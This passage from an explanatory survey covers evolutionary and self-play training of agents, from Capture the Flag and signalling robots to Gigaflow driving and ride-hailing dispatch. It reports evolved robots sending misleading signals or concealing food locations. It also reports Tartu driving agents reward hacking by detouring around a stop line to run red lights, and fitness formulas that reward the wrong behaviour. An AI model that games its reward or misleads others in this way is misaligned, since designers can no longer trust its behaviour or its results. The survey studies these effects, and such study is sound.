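Forty people with experience of such games played in tournaments with and against the agents on unfamiliar maps. On average, a pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and they won only 5% of those games.

Part of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and better aim. They took 258 milliseconds to respond to an opponent who came into view, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48% of people's. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level without retraining them, the agents still won more often than people did. At long range, people had the advantage, probably because they saw a sharper image and could aim more finely.

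Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses in the agents. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, they won consistently by working out the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games even after twelve hours. The agents had exploitable habits, but to find them the testers had to study the same map repeatedly, which the agents' training partners never did.

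### When cooperation has to evolve

In Capture the Flag, teammates win or lose together, so selection favors agents that help their team. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) studied games in which an agent must give something up to help the group.

In Cleanup, five players collect apples in a field. The apples grow only if somebody leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so players who quickly pick everything leave little for later. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to take 50 away from another player.

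The fast loop was reinforcement learning. An agent's total reward was the points it earned in the game plus an internal reward, which came from a network with two hidden neurons. The network's inputs were running records of the points each of the five players had recently earned. The weight of each point halved after about 27 steps, so the agent could respond to a companion's success even if the two collected apples at different times.

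In the slow loop, PBT evolved a population of 50 agents. It changed the reward network's weights by adding or subtracting 0.1, so these rewards could change sign, unlike those in the Capture the Flag tables. An agent could evolve to be rewarded for its companions' success, penalised for it or unaffected by it. Fitness counted only points earned in the game, averaged over many games, so a reward network that simply gave an agent higher rewards did not improve its chances of selection.

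Wang and colleagues varied how they grouped the agents and whether each agent had its own reward network.

| Grouping | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | No points in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | Same as random grouping |
| Cooperators with cooperators | One per agent | Very high in both games |
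| Random | One shared by all five players | Equally high in both games |

Individual reward networks failed in random groups because cleaning helps the group but lowers the cleaner's own score. Suppose one player gives up 10 apples to clean, which makes 40 extra apples grow for the other four. The group gains 30 apples, but the cleaner has 10 fewer and each of the others has 10 more. If selection compares individual scores, it removes the cleaner's reward network and copies those of the players who stayed in the field.

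Grouping cooperators together helps cleaners, because each one also benefits from the others' cleaning. But grouping wasn't enough by itself. Without a reward network, cleaning still gave an agent no immediate reward, so reinforcement learning did little to sustain it.

The shared network solved the problem differently. In each game, all five players had different policies but the same reward network, which came from a separate population. Each policy was selected on its own player's points, and each reward network on the total for all five. In the example, a network that makes cleaning attractive gains 30 points, whichever player does the cleaning. The shared network worked as well as a reward for fairness that researchers had earlier designed by hand.

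The best reward networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' success rewarding. Harvest required a more complicated network, with two parts that had opposing effects, perhaps because agents also had to discourage others from picking too much.

Whether the agents cooperated therefore depended on what was compared during selection. In the shared version, the designers used the group's total as the fitness of a reward network. In the other successful version, they sorted the agents by how cooperative they had been. Sorting requires a reliable measure of cooperation, such as the time each player had spent cleaning, and there may be no such measure for real agents. All the agents could also see exactly how many points everyone had earned. Wang and colleagues mention hidden rewards and deception as subjects for later work.

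### Robots that signal near food

Selection had already affected honest signals in much simpler agents. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved small wheeled robots that searched in groups of ten an arena containing a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see.

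The robots didn't learn during their lives and had no internal reward. A network with a few dozen connections controlled each robot's wheels and blue light, and evolution set the network's weights. A robot's score rose with time spent at the food and fell with time spent at the poison. The blue light had no meaning at the start, and signalling itself did not count toward the score.

The experiment ran for 500 generations under four conditions. The ten robots in a group were either genetically alike or unrelated, and selection chose either the best individual robots or the best groups. Useful signals evolved readily when the members of a group were alike and when selection acted on groups. Some populations signalled near food, and others near poison. An established system tended to prevent a better one from replacing it, because a robot that changed the meaning of its light would only have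 confused the others.

Unrelated robots selected as individuals evolved misleading signals instead. They tended to light up away from the food, which drew others in the wrong direction, and their groups did worse as a result.

Biologists explain such results with Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping if

r × b > c

where r is the relatedness between helper and helped, b is the benefit and c is the cost to the helper. Suppose a robot that lights up at the food loses 20 points to crowding, while the robots it attracts gain 60 between them. If they are all genetically identical, r is 1 and signalling spreads, since 60 is more than 20. If they are unrelated, r is 0 and it dies out. Choosing whole groups can favour the signal even among unrelated robots, because the group's total rises by 40. The shared reward networks in Cleanup succeeded for the same reason.

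Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied the competitive case more closely in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*. In the first generations, the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, and their combined light helped others find it. Selection then favoured robots that flashed less near food.

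The robots never entirely stopped giving away information about where food was. As the light became a poorer guide to food, other robots relied on it less, so a robot gained less by hiding that information. Selection against flashing weakened until new mutations balanced it, and the population kept a mixture of signalling habits.

#### Whether this counts as deception

In everyday use, deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the robots could do this. A network with a few dozen connections linking sensors to wheels and a light has no evident way to represent what another robot believes. Nor could any robot plan a false signal and then check whether it had worked.

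Biologists often define deception more narrowly. A signal is deceptive if it makes the receiver act as it would in some other situation and the sender benefits at the receiver's expense. This definition doesn't require intent, so it covers a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes. It also covers the robots that lit up away from food, because others approached them as they would have approached a useful signal.

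The definition of deception fits the 2009 result less well. A robot that stays dark at the food withholds information but sends no false signal, so "concealment" is the better word. In both experiments, selection among unrelated competitors was enough to make signals unreliable, with no reward for misleading others and no learning. These results are evidence about when signals can be trusted, but very weak evidence about whether a more capable agent would mislead others on purpose.

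### Survival as the only criterion

A person still wrote the score used to select the robots. Some recent work uses no score, and an agent leaves descendants only if it lives long enough to produce them.

In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of non-episodic neuroevolution in large multi-agent environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) put thousands of agents on a grid of about 100,000 cells. Each agent loses energy at every step and gains it by eating. If its energy stays above a threshold for long enough, it produces a slightly mutated copy of itself on the same cell, whether or not it outperforms other agents. It dies if its energy stays too low for too long or it reaches a maximum age.

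The world never resets, so agents inherit the conditions their ancestors left behind. Food grows back faster where more food remains, as in Harvest, and a population that strips an area leaves its descendants with little to eat. Hamon and colleagues report that agents still evolved sustainable ways of foraging. One likely reason is that offspring appear beside their parents, so overeating harms an agent's relatives first.

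The agents' networks have a memory, so the agents can adjust to what they meet during their lives, although the networks' weights change only by mutation. The largest runs took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

A project at Harvard's Kempner Institute works in a similar way. Aaron Walsman leads the project, and Joseph Bejjani is the study's first author. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes worlds of up to about a million cells with tens of thousands of agents. The agents have to find food and water, avoid hazards and reproduce. They have no reward or learning signal, and change only through mutation.

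The researchers varied what the agents could sense and how large the world was, but did not reward travelling or fighting. When food and water were far apart, agents with better sensors, such as a compass, reliably evolved long journeys between the two. Sensor quality also affected whether agents evolved to attack one another, since the winner of a fight takes everything on the square.

In small worlds, useful behaviour sometimes evolved and then disappeared after bad luck or the spread of a harmful mutation. Larger populations recovered better. This also helps explain why evolution alone did poorly in the rebuilt Ackley and Littman world, where each trial lasted 2,000 steps, while those at Harvard lasted millions.

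*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) combines survival with an internal reward. Its simulated creatures learn by reinforcement learning, and each inherits from its mother a set of reward weights and a record of how much reward to expect from each source. Parents adjust both based on their own experience before passing them on, which is Lamarckian inheritance applied to the reward instead of the policy.

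Bailey tested the problem that the foragers face when the red berries turn poisonous. His populations gave up a harmful behaviour that was rewarded at first, did more of a beneficial one and responded appropriately to new objects. Selection wasn't the only cause, because an update rule also changed the rewards directly from one generation to the next.

Even without a score, the designer of each of these worlds influences what evolves by deciding how much energy a plant gives, how much movement uses and when an agent may reproduce. Those choices determine which behaviour leaves the most descendants. An agent can't raise a score while failing at the task it was meant to measure, because there is no score, but it can still survive by exploiting a mistake in the simulated physics. The designer also has less control over what evolves. If the agents at Harvard start fighting over food, fighting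 is part of how they survive, and there is no reward for it that the designer could reduce.

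## Learning to drive on a road full of copies

Agents in the largest simulated driving populations do not reproduce. Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, puts up to 150 road users on a simulated map and controls all of them with the same neural network. The network learns by self-play, without any recordings of human driving.

After each episode, the simulator places new agents at random, all with the latest version of the same network, rather than breeding from some drivers and culling others. Drivers that crashed and drivers that did well both contribute experience to the next update.

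The Apple team used selection only before the main training run. They ran PBT on a simplified, single-map version of Gigaflow to choose some settings, including the learning rate schedule and the 0.3 seconds between decisions. Selection could have affected the finished driver's habits only through those settings. Otherwise, the habits come from the reward, the simulator and the other agents on the road.

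### How the shared network learns

At each decision, an agent receives numbers that describe its own vehicle, the nearby road, the traffic lights and the 20 nearest road users. The numbers don't include the others' destinations. The policy then assigns a probability to each of 12 actions, each of which combines one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three changes in sideways acceleration.

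Gigaflow trains its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used gradient method. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the total reward an agent will collect from its current situation onward. The policy and the critic have about three million weights each.

Suppose the critic predicts a total reward of 0.60 for a car approaching a junction. The car brakes, and the reward it then collects plus the critic's prediction for its new situation comes to 0.75. The advantage of braking is the difference, 0.15, so PPO makes braking more likely in similar situations. If the sum had been 0.45, PPO would have made braking less likely.

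Each update has to stay small, because the experience came from the old policy and says little about a very different one. For every action, PPO maximises

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where A is the advantage and r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. If the old policy braked with probability 0.20, raising that to 0.24 improves the score, but raising it further gains nothing until the agents have collected new experience.

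Most driving is uneventful, and the critic soon predicts it almost perfectly. Gigaflow discards any moment whose advantage is less than 1% of a running average of the largest advantages. This removes about 80% of the experience and raises training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. The filter selects moments to learn from regardless of how well each driver did overall.

### Making the copies behave differently

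If all the agents had the same reward weights, the network would practise against only one kind of driver. Gigaflow avoids this by reward conditioning. At the start of each episode, every agent draws its own reward weights at random, and the network receives them as part of its input. The table shows some of the reward terms.

| Event | Reward | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | +1 | Fixed |
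| Colliding | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −weight | 0 to 1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit | −weight at each decision | 0 to 0.1 |

Other terms cover the car's direction, its position in the lane, reversing and forward progress.

The weights can change whether a driver stops at a red light. Rewards in Gigaflow lose 0.1% of their value for each decision of delay. Suppose a car has one goal left, and a red light will hold it up for 10 seconds, or about 33 decisions. Waiting lowers the value of the goal from 1 to 0.97. A driver with a red-light weight of 0.02 gains by going through if the junction is clear, while a driver with a weight of 0.5 does better to wait.

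If the light stayed red for five minutes, the goal would lose 63% of its value, and even the second driver would gain by running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds during training. The trained drivers still waited at longer red lights in later tests. The network has no memory, so its decisions can't depend on how long it has already waited.

An agent sees its own weights but not those of other agents, so it can't be sure that the car ahead will stop. Agents also vary in size, from roughly a pedestrian's footprint to a vehicle seven metres long. Up to 5% of them sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. Gigaflow leaves these faulty agents' experience out of training, so the network learns to handle their behaviour without imitating it.

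A network given different weights may ignore them. Researchers at the University of Tartu tested this in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, using a similar system with collision weights between 0 and 1. Pairs in which at least one car had a collision weight below 0.1 should make up 19% of all pairs, but they accounted for 49% of collisions. Cars also kept close to the lane position their weights favoured. The weight for leaving the road had less effect. Cars with very low weights left the road more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no difference.

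After training, a designer can choose the weights, so the same network can drive both a cautious car in a test and the impatient cars around it.

### Ten days and 1.6 billion kilometres

Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on one computer with eight graphics processors. In under 10 days, its agents drive 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million km at public cloud prices, or less than $8,000 for the whole run.

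They tested how much of this experience the network needed by blocking all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million steps of training, cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided one another, but only the cars on the right got through. Cars in the far lane began to merge after about five billion steps, and after 100 billion all of them merged reliably. The network needed the full trillion steps to learn a harder test, in which road closures forced three streams of traffic into one and some cars had to make U-turns.

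### Results on three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained network on three benchmarks without further training on any of them. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. nuPlan and Waymax use scenes from recorded city traffic, each lasting around 8 to 15 seconds. Scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
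|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, Val14 test set | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

The earlier systems had been designed or trained for a particular benchmark, so the results are strong evidence that self-play can produce a generally capable simulated driver. They are weaker evidence about a driver that has to rely on cameras, because neither Gigaflow nor the hand-written program that held the earlier CARLA record relied on them.

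Gigaflow also had some advantage on CARLA, because it trained on 128 stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of eight CARLA maps. The style of road was therefore familiar, though the hazards were new. Gigaflow had not trained on the nuPlan or Waymax maps. Waymax has no official overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made one from distance driven, collisions and departures from the road.

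### Who caused the collisions

Most of the other cars in nuPlan and Waymax follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for speeding up and slowing down:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s\* its target gap for safety. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s, with a target speed of 15 m/s and a target gap of 10 metres. If the actual gap is 20 metres, it accelerates at 0.55a. If the gap is 8 metres, it brakes at 0.76a.

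The formula controls only speed. In Waymax, the cars follow the paths that the recorded drivers took, even if Gigaflow's car is now in the way. This matters because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blamed most of Gigaflow's collisions on the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Collisions | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 15 in 1,118 scenes | 9 from bad starting positions or sensor errors, 4 from pedestrians who walked into the car, 2 from other cars running red lights |
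| Waymax | 187 in 44,097 scenes | 55.6% from unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars, 41.7% from scenes that began with a collision, 2.7% (five scenes) avoidable by Gigaflow |

On CARLA, 33% of all infractions were attributed to gridlock caused by other cars, 20% to pedestrians and cyclists who darted out, and 16% to imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights. The remaining 31% fell outside these categories.

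These are the developers' own judgements, although they released videos of every infraction. The starting positions are clearly a fault of the benchmark, since no driver can avoid a collision that has already happened. The recorded human paths also produce collisions in 0.61% of Waymax scenes, more than Gigaflow's 0.43%. The 104 or so collisions that the team blamed on IDM cars are harder to judge. The team wanted a defensive driver that didn't depend on others to cooperate, and a more defensive one might have avoided some of these collisions.

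### What 17.5 years between incidents means

In a separate test, Gigaflow's cars averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. An incident was any collision or departure from the road.

This figure isn't comparable with the American rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km or so. The Gigaflow figure is stricter because it counts minor contacts that nobody would report to the police, but the roads were much easier. All 50 drivers in each world were copies of the same network, set to drive cautiously. The team removed the random errors in how vehicles responded, restored regular traffic lights and made every vehicle appear 10 cm larger on each side. The drivers also made 15 decisions a second, compared with about three in training.

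The test therefore shows that Gigaflow can simulate orderly traffic for a very long time with hardly any accidents. That is useful, since other simulators tend to break down sooner, but the test doesn't measure how often the simulated drivers would crash among human drivers.

Faults in the simulator also mattered more as the driving improved. Some apparent departures from the road were caused by gaps between lanes less than a millimetre wide, which came from rounding errors in the map files. The team trained many networks, watched videos of the remaining accidents and fixed the bugs they found, which also improved the benchmark scores.

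### Trying the approach on a real city

The Tartu researchers want to put a self-play driver on their city's roads. They used many of Gigaflow's ideas with PufferDrive, an openly available driving simulator, and trained on a detailed map of Tartu. Each episode had 32 moving and parked agents in a 200-by-200-metre area, along with pedestrians on fixed paths and up to 48 more stationary vehicles.

Two small networks trained by PPO both scored far below Gigaflow on CARLA. One used Deep Sets, a design similar to Gigaflow's, with an added memory. The other was a transformer, the type of network used in most language models.

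| | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving score, official test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA driving score, LAV routes | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA driving score, Longest6 routes | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Training roads | 136 km of CARLA lanes, in 128 versions | 436 km of Tartu lanes | 436 km of Tartu lanes |
| Weights | 6 million | 596,000 | 638,000 |
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
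| Hardware | 8 processors, under 10 days | 1 newer processor, 8–10 days | 1 newer processor, 8–10 days |

The Tartu drivers had smaller networks and much less practice than Gigaflow's, and they first drove on CARLA's roads in the test, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed to the gap. Gigaflow's cars needed about 950 years of driving before they merged reliably at the blocked highway, which is more practice than either Tartu network had.

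The driving score also exaggerates the difference in basic skill. For each route, CARLA multiplies the share completed by a penalty factor that falls with every infraction. The transformer completed 84% of the official test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 97%, but its average penalty factor was 0.41 against Gigaflow's 0.95. It hit other vehicles about as often as Gigaflow did. Over all three sets of routes, it had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian.

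On Waymax, where traffic rules matter less, the transformer scored 96.4 and Gigaflow 99.2. The best earlier system, which imitated recorded human drivers, scored at most 94.3. So the Tartu driver was reasonably good at staying on the road and avoiding other cars, but poor at obeying CARLA's rules.

### What caused the Tartu drivers' failures

Red-light violations were the transformer's most common infraction on all three sets of routes. The researchers inspected 110 of them and found that about 84% came from a difference between the red-light rules in the training simulator and in CARLA. In training, a car lost reward if any part of it was over the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes.

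The other 16%, about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, and the penalty applied only to crossing that line. The car therefore moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and ran the red light without losing any reward. The fault is in the reward, so more training might not remove the habit. A driver that gets better at collecting reward could also get better at avoiding the line. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction itself on red.

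Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, even though the Tartu team believe its rule was very similar to theirs. They don't know why the results differ. Their experiment shows that this kind of penalty can produce the detour, but not that it usually will.

Stop signs were a simpler problem. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs. Because yield signs are much more common in the city, the researchers treated every stop or yield line as a yield line and gave no penalty for crossing one. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for someone but in the wrong place. The reward explains both groups, because it gave the car no reason to stop at an empty junction. The remaining 14% were dangerous because the car didn't give way when it should have.

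The researchers then tested whether the stop lines had any effect. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide unless one of them slowed down. None ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome of only one encounter.

The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who should go first. The reward was again the cause, because it penalised collisions but not taking another car's turn. Self-play helped hide the problem, since both cars ran the same network and coordinated anyway. A human driver on the side road normally expects to wait, and one on the main road expects to go.

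At crosswalks, the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 tests. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped in 14% of tests, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. A driver trained to avoid collisions has little reason to stop if it can pass safely behind. The simulator probably made this worse, because its pedestrians followed fixed paths and never hesitated or stepped back, so the car could rely on them to keep walking. The car's observations also didn't distinguish pedestrians from other objects, because the sensors on the real Tartu car don't.

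Some failures came entirely from the simulator. In early experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage, because the simulated tyres never lost their grip. The fastest a car can take a bend is

v = √(μ × g × R)

where μ is the friction between tyre and road, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and R is the radius of the bend. With a radius of 10 metres and a friction of 1, the limit is 9.9 m/s, or about 36 km/h. Taking the same bend at 72 km/h would need four times as much grip. The researchers added this limit and gave each car a friction value between 0.7 and 1.3, which the network couldn't see. A car that entered a bend too fast now ran wide.

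Training also made each car's steering and acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker than the network's output specified. Drivers trained without this variation learned to control one exact simulated car, and made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicles respond less directly.

Too little training is a more likely cause of the failures that the reward already penalised. The researchers watched 56 Waymax failures. In 18% the car drove into the edge of the road, in 14% its rear end caught the edge as it turned away, and in 13% it left too little room when passing another vehicle. These failures look like imprecise driving, which more practice might improve. Larger networks might help too. Size made little difference in the researchers' preliminary tests, but those tests can't show what a larger network would do with Gigaflow's amount of experience.

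The drivers also learned to turn from the correct lane, a rule that nobody had rewarded directly. In 127 of 128 tests in which a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes before turning. Turning from the correct lane is usually also the easiest way to reach the next goal without hitting anyone. Stopping at an empty junction, by contrast, only delays the car, so it needs its own reward.

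### Whether self-play deserves the credit

Gigaflow's results could be due as much to the amount of practice as to training among copies. Engineers at the car maker Xiaomi tested this in *DriveZero* (2026). They trained a driver by PPO in scenes from nuPlan, where the surrounding vehicles either replayed their recorded movements or followed IDM. They also trained versions in which the same network controlled up to ten of the other vehicles.

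The ordinary driver averaged 93.01 over six nuPlan tests, and the best self-play version averaged 93.11. Each did better on three of the six. Three other self-play versions, with extra disturbances or altered training data, averaged between 92.24 and 92.40. These results give no sign of a consistent advantage, though the comparison wasn't equal, because the self-play drivers had a quarter as many worlds and twice as many updates. The engineers also reported the best saved version from each run.

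The engineers attribute this to the nuPlan benchmark, where other vehicles also replay recordings or follow IDM. The ordinary driver had therefore trained with the same kinds of traffic it met in the test. Gigaflow had never practised with IDM cars and still scored 93.8 on the Val14 test that uses them, against 94.3 for Xiaomi's driver. Self-play may therefore be most useful when the designer doesn't know what the other drivers will be like. Xiaomi uses self-play for real-world deployment, arguing that scripted cars don't respond as people do. This is reasonable, but the nuPlan scores can't confirm it.

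A second experiment in *DriveZero* shows that these scores are a poor measure of whether a driver obeys some traffic rules. Adding a penalty for running red lights cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but the driver's score fell in all six tests, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. nuPlan doesn't count red-light violations, so a driver that waits at a light loses progress without gaining any points for it. The Xiaomi driver with the headline scores had no red-light penalty in its reward.

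*TerraZero*, from the driving-software company Applied Intuition, combines self-play with scripted traffic. Its engineers criticise Gigaflow for training only on synthetic maps and for leaving out construction sites, crashed vehicles and pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. They added all three, along with cars that follow IDM or a more elaborate planner. They call the mixture "population play", but it involves no selection, because the scripted road users never improve and the learning agents share one network.

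TerraZero scored 94.2 on Val14, only 0.4 points above Gigaflow. Its advantage over other systems is clearer on InterPlan, a set of nuPlan scenes altered to include roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers. It scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner, though nobody has reported an InterPlan score for Gigaflow. TerraZero's engineers acknowledge that these scenes resemble the ones it trained on, so the result is stronger evidence for adding rare hazards to training than for self-play alone.

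Applied Intuition's later work, *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different ways of moving and different rewards. In Gigaflow, by contrast, a pedestrian is a very small vehicle with the same steering model and the same kinds of reward as a truck. Pedestrians in *SHRED* lose reward for straying into the road and have no reason to follow a lane. A car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian.

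SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619 on how closely their simulated traffic matched recorded traffic. On this scale, the recordings themselves score 0.722 and vehicles that never move score 0.501. The difference between the two systems is small, and they differ in too many ways to identify its cause. SHRED is better compared with a version of itself that gave all road users the same rewards and the same way of moving. That version scored 0.604.

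The designers achieved that gain by specifying in more detail how each kind of road user should behave, and the Tartu researchers propose the same remedy for crosswalks and red lights. They haven't found a general way to calculate whether a car has properly given way at a stop line. For such rules, they suggest combining self-play with examples of human driving.

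## Matching riders to drivers and stimuli to samples

Engineers use the word "matching" for deciding which ride-hailing car goes to which passenger. Psychologists use it for a test in which an animal or a program sees two things in turn and reports whether they are the same. The two tasks have little else in common. A ride-hailing company has to divide a limited number of cars among competing passengers, whereas the psychological test needs only one agent, which has to remember what it saw.

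### Pairing drivers with riders

Suppose drivers A and B are free and riders 1 and 2 are waiting. The table gives the pickup times in minutes.

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 | 3 |
| Driver B | 3 | 9 |

One simple method assigns the shortest pickup first. It sends A two minutes to rider 1, which leaves B to drive nine minutes to rider 2, a total of 11 minutes. Sending A to rider 2 and B to rider 1 takes 3 + 3 = 6 minutes. Rider 1 waits one minute longer, but rider 2 waits six minutes less.

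Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Each driver takes at most one rider, each rider gets at most one driver, and the aim is to find the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. Ten drivers and ten riders can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, so checking every possibility soon becomes impractical. The Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, from the 1950s, finds the best set in a number of steps that grows only with the cube of the number of drivers.

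The Gale–Shapley algorithm instead looks for a stable pairing, in which no driver and rider would both prefer each other to the partners they have. In the example, driver A and rider 1 are closest to each other, so a stable pairing has to put them together, and the total goes back up to 11 minutes.

*Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Tang and colleagues) describes how the Chinese company DiDi matched riders to drivers when it was handling tens of millions of requests a day. The system gathered requests for a few seconds and then paired the whole batch with drivers at once. A longer interval gives the system more pairs to choose from, but riders wait longer for a reply. DiDi minimised pickup distance instead of pickup time, because the time has to be predicted.

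If the system maximised the total price to raise drivers' income, it would ignore how far away the drivers were, because the price of a trip doesn't depend on which driver takes it. When riders outnumbered drivers, it would pick the most expensive trips, and riders who wanted short trips could lose out in one batch after another.

### Valuing where a driver ends up

The best pairing for one batch can leave drivers in the wrong places for the next. A driver who finishes a trip in the city centre at five o'clock will probably get another straight away, while one who finishes in a quiet suburb may have to drive back empty. DiDi's engineers therefore divided the map into hexagons and the day into intervals of a few minutes, and used reinforcement learning to estimate a value V for each hexagon and interval. V is the income a driver in that place at that time can expect over the rest of the day.

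Leaving aside the discount on later income, methods of this kind can score a trip by

gain = price + V(destination, arrival time) − V(current place, current time)

Suppose V is 60 where a driver is now. A trip that pays 20 and ends where V is 25 has a gain of 20 + 25 − 60 = −15. A trip that pays 12 and ends where V is 55 has a gain of 7, so the lower-paying trip is better for this driver. If a second driver takes that trip from a place where V is 40, the gain is 27. Maximising the total gain therefore tends to move drivers out of quiet areas and keep others where demand is high.

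The engineers estimated V from what drivers earned under the current dispatch rule, used V to improve the rule, and repeated both steps. They had no population of dispatchers to select from. Learning values and then using them to match riders to drivers goes back to work published in 2018, according to *RideSkill* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Most learned dispatch since then has also used reinforcement learning.

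*GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer DiDi system in which one network learns from completed rides and picks rider–driver pairs one at a time. The network replaces an existing system that predicts whether a driver will accept a trip and whether either side will then cancel, combines these predictions in a handwritten formula, and pairs each batch of riders and drivers with the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm. GenMatch uses neither reinforcement learning nor selection.

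In a two-week live test in three cities outside China, GenMatch raised the completion rate by 3.86% and driver income by 2.99%. Cancellations by drivers who had accepted a trip fell by 6.99%, and average pickup time fell by 1.84%. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that replaced only the predictions. It cut pickup time by 4.85% but raised the completion rate by only 1.93%, so a company that looked only at pickup time would choose the version that completes fewer rides.

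In simulations built from DiDi's records, two methods that learn the value of future positions did worse than the existing system on every measure. Future positions may still matter, since GenMatch also uses an estimate of future value as an input.

### What evolves in RideSkill

RideSkill does use selection. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Huawei designed it for shared rides, in which a car can pick up more passengers on the way. Instead of network weights, it evolves short Python programs written by a language model, Claude Opus 4.8. The finished programs run without the language model.

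There are three kinds of program. A skill scores each possible pairing of a vehicle and a request. One skill might favour short detours and another high fares. The combiner chooses up to three skills for each vehicle and sets their weights, depending on how full the vehicle is and what the company currently wants. An optimiser then finds the set of pairings with the highest total score, giving each vehicle at most one new request at a time.

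The repositioner sends idle vehicles to areas with predicted demand. It handles them one by one and lowers an area's remaining predicted demand each time it sends a vehicle there, so that the vehicles don't all go to the same place.

RideSkill uses (μ+λ) selection, in which four parent programs (μ) produce four children (λ) and the best four of the eight become the next parents. Because parents compete with their children, a program survives until four better ones appear. Zhao and colleagues call this an evolution strategy, in an older sense of the term that doesn't involve estimating a gradient.

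The language model usually produces a child by reading one parent's code and results and rewriting the code. With 35% probability, it combines two parents instead. It also writes one new program from scratch in every generation. When selecting combiners, RideSkill reserves a place for the best program on each family of objectives, so a specialist can survive even if its average score is poor.

### How RideSkill measures fitness

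The language model writes a separate fitness formula for each skill, using measures such as detour time and the number of completed trips. The formula stays fixed during the search, and afterwards the model compares the skill's measured behaviour with its stated purpose. If the formula rewarded the wrong behaviour, the model writes a new one and the search starts again. This check is sensible, but it relies on the same model that wrote the faulty formula.

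The combiner has to work for many objectives whose rewards differ greatly in size. For each task, RideSkill therefore subtracts the group's average reward from a program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Fitness is the average of these scores over all the tasks. Suppose three programs try two tasks:

| Program | Reward on task 1 | Reward on task 2 | Total reward | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
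| P | 9,000 | 30 | 9,030 | −0.15 |
| Q | 9,100 | 10 | 9,110 | −0.08 |
| R | 9,050 | 26 | 9,076 | 0.23 |

Q has the highest total because task 1 has much larger rewards. R has the highest fitness because it is average on task 1 and above average on task 2. These scores are relative to the current group, so RideSkill can't compare them across generations. At the end, it reruns the leaders from all generations on the same new tasks, which also reduces the chance of choosing a program that was only lucky.

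Zhao and colleagues compare the repositioner's reward with the reward from leaving every idle vehicle parked during the same simulated period. They standardise the difference in the same way.

### RideSkill's results and what the reward hides

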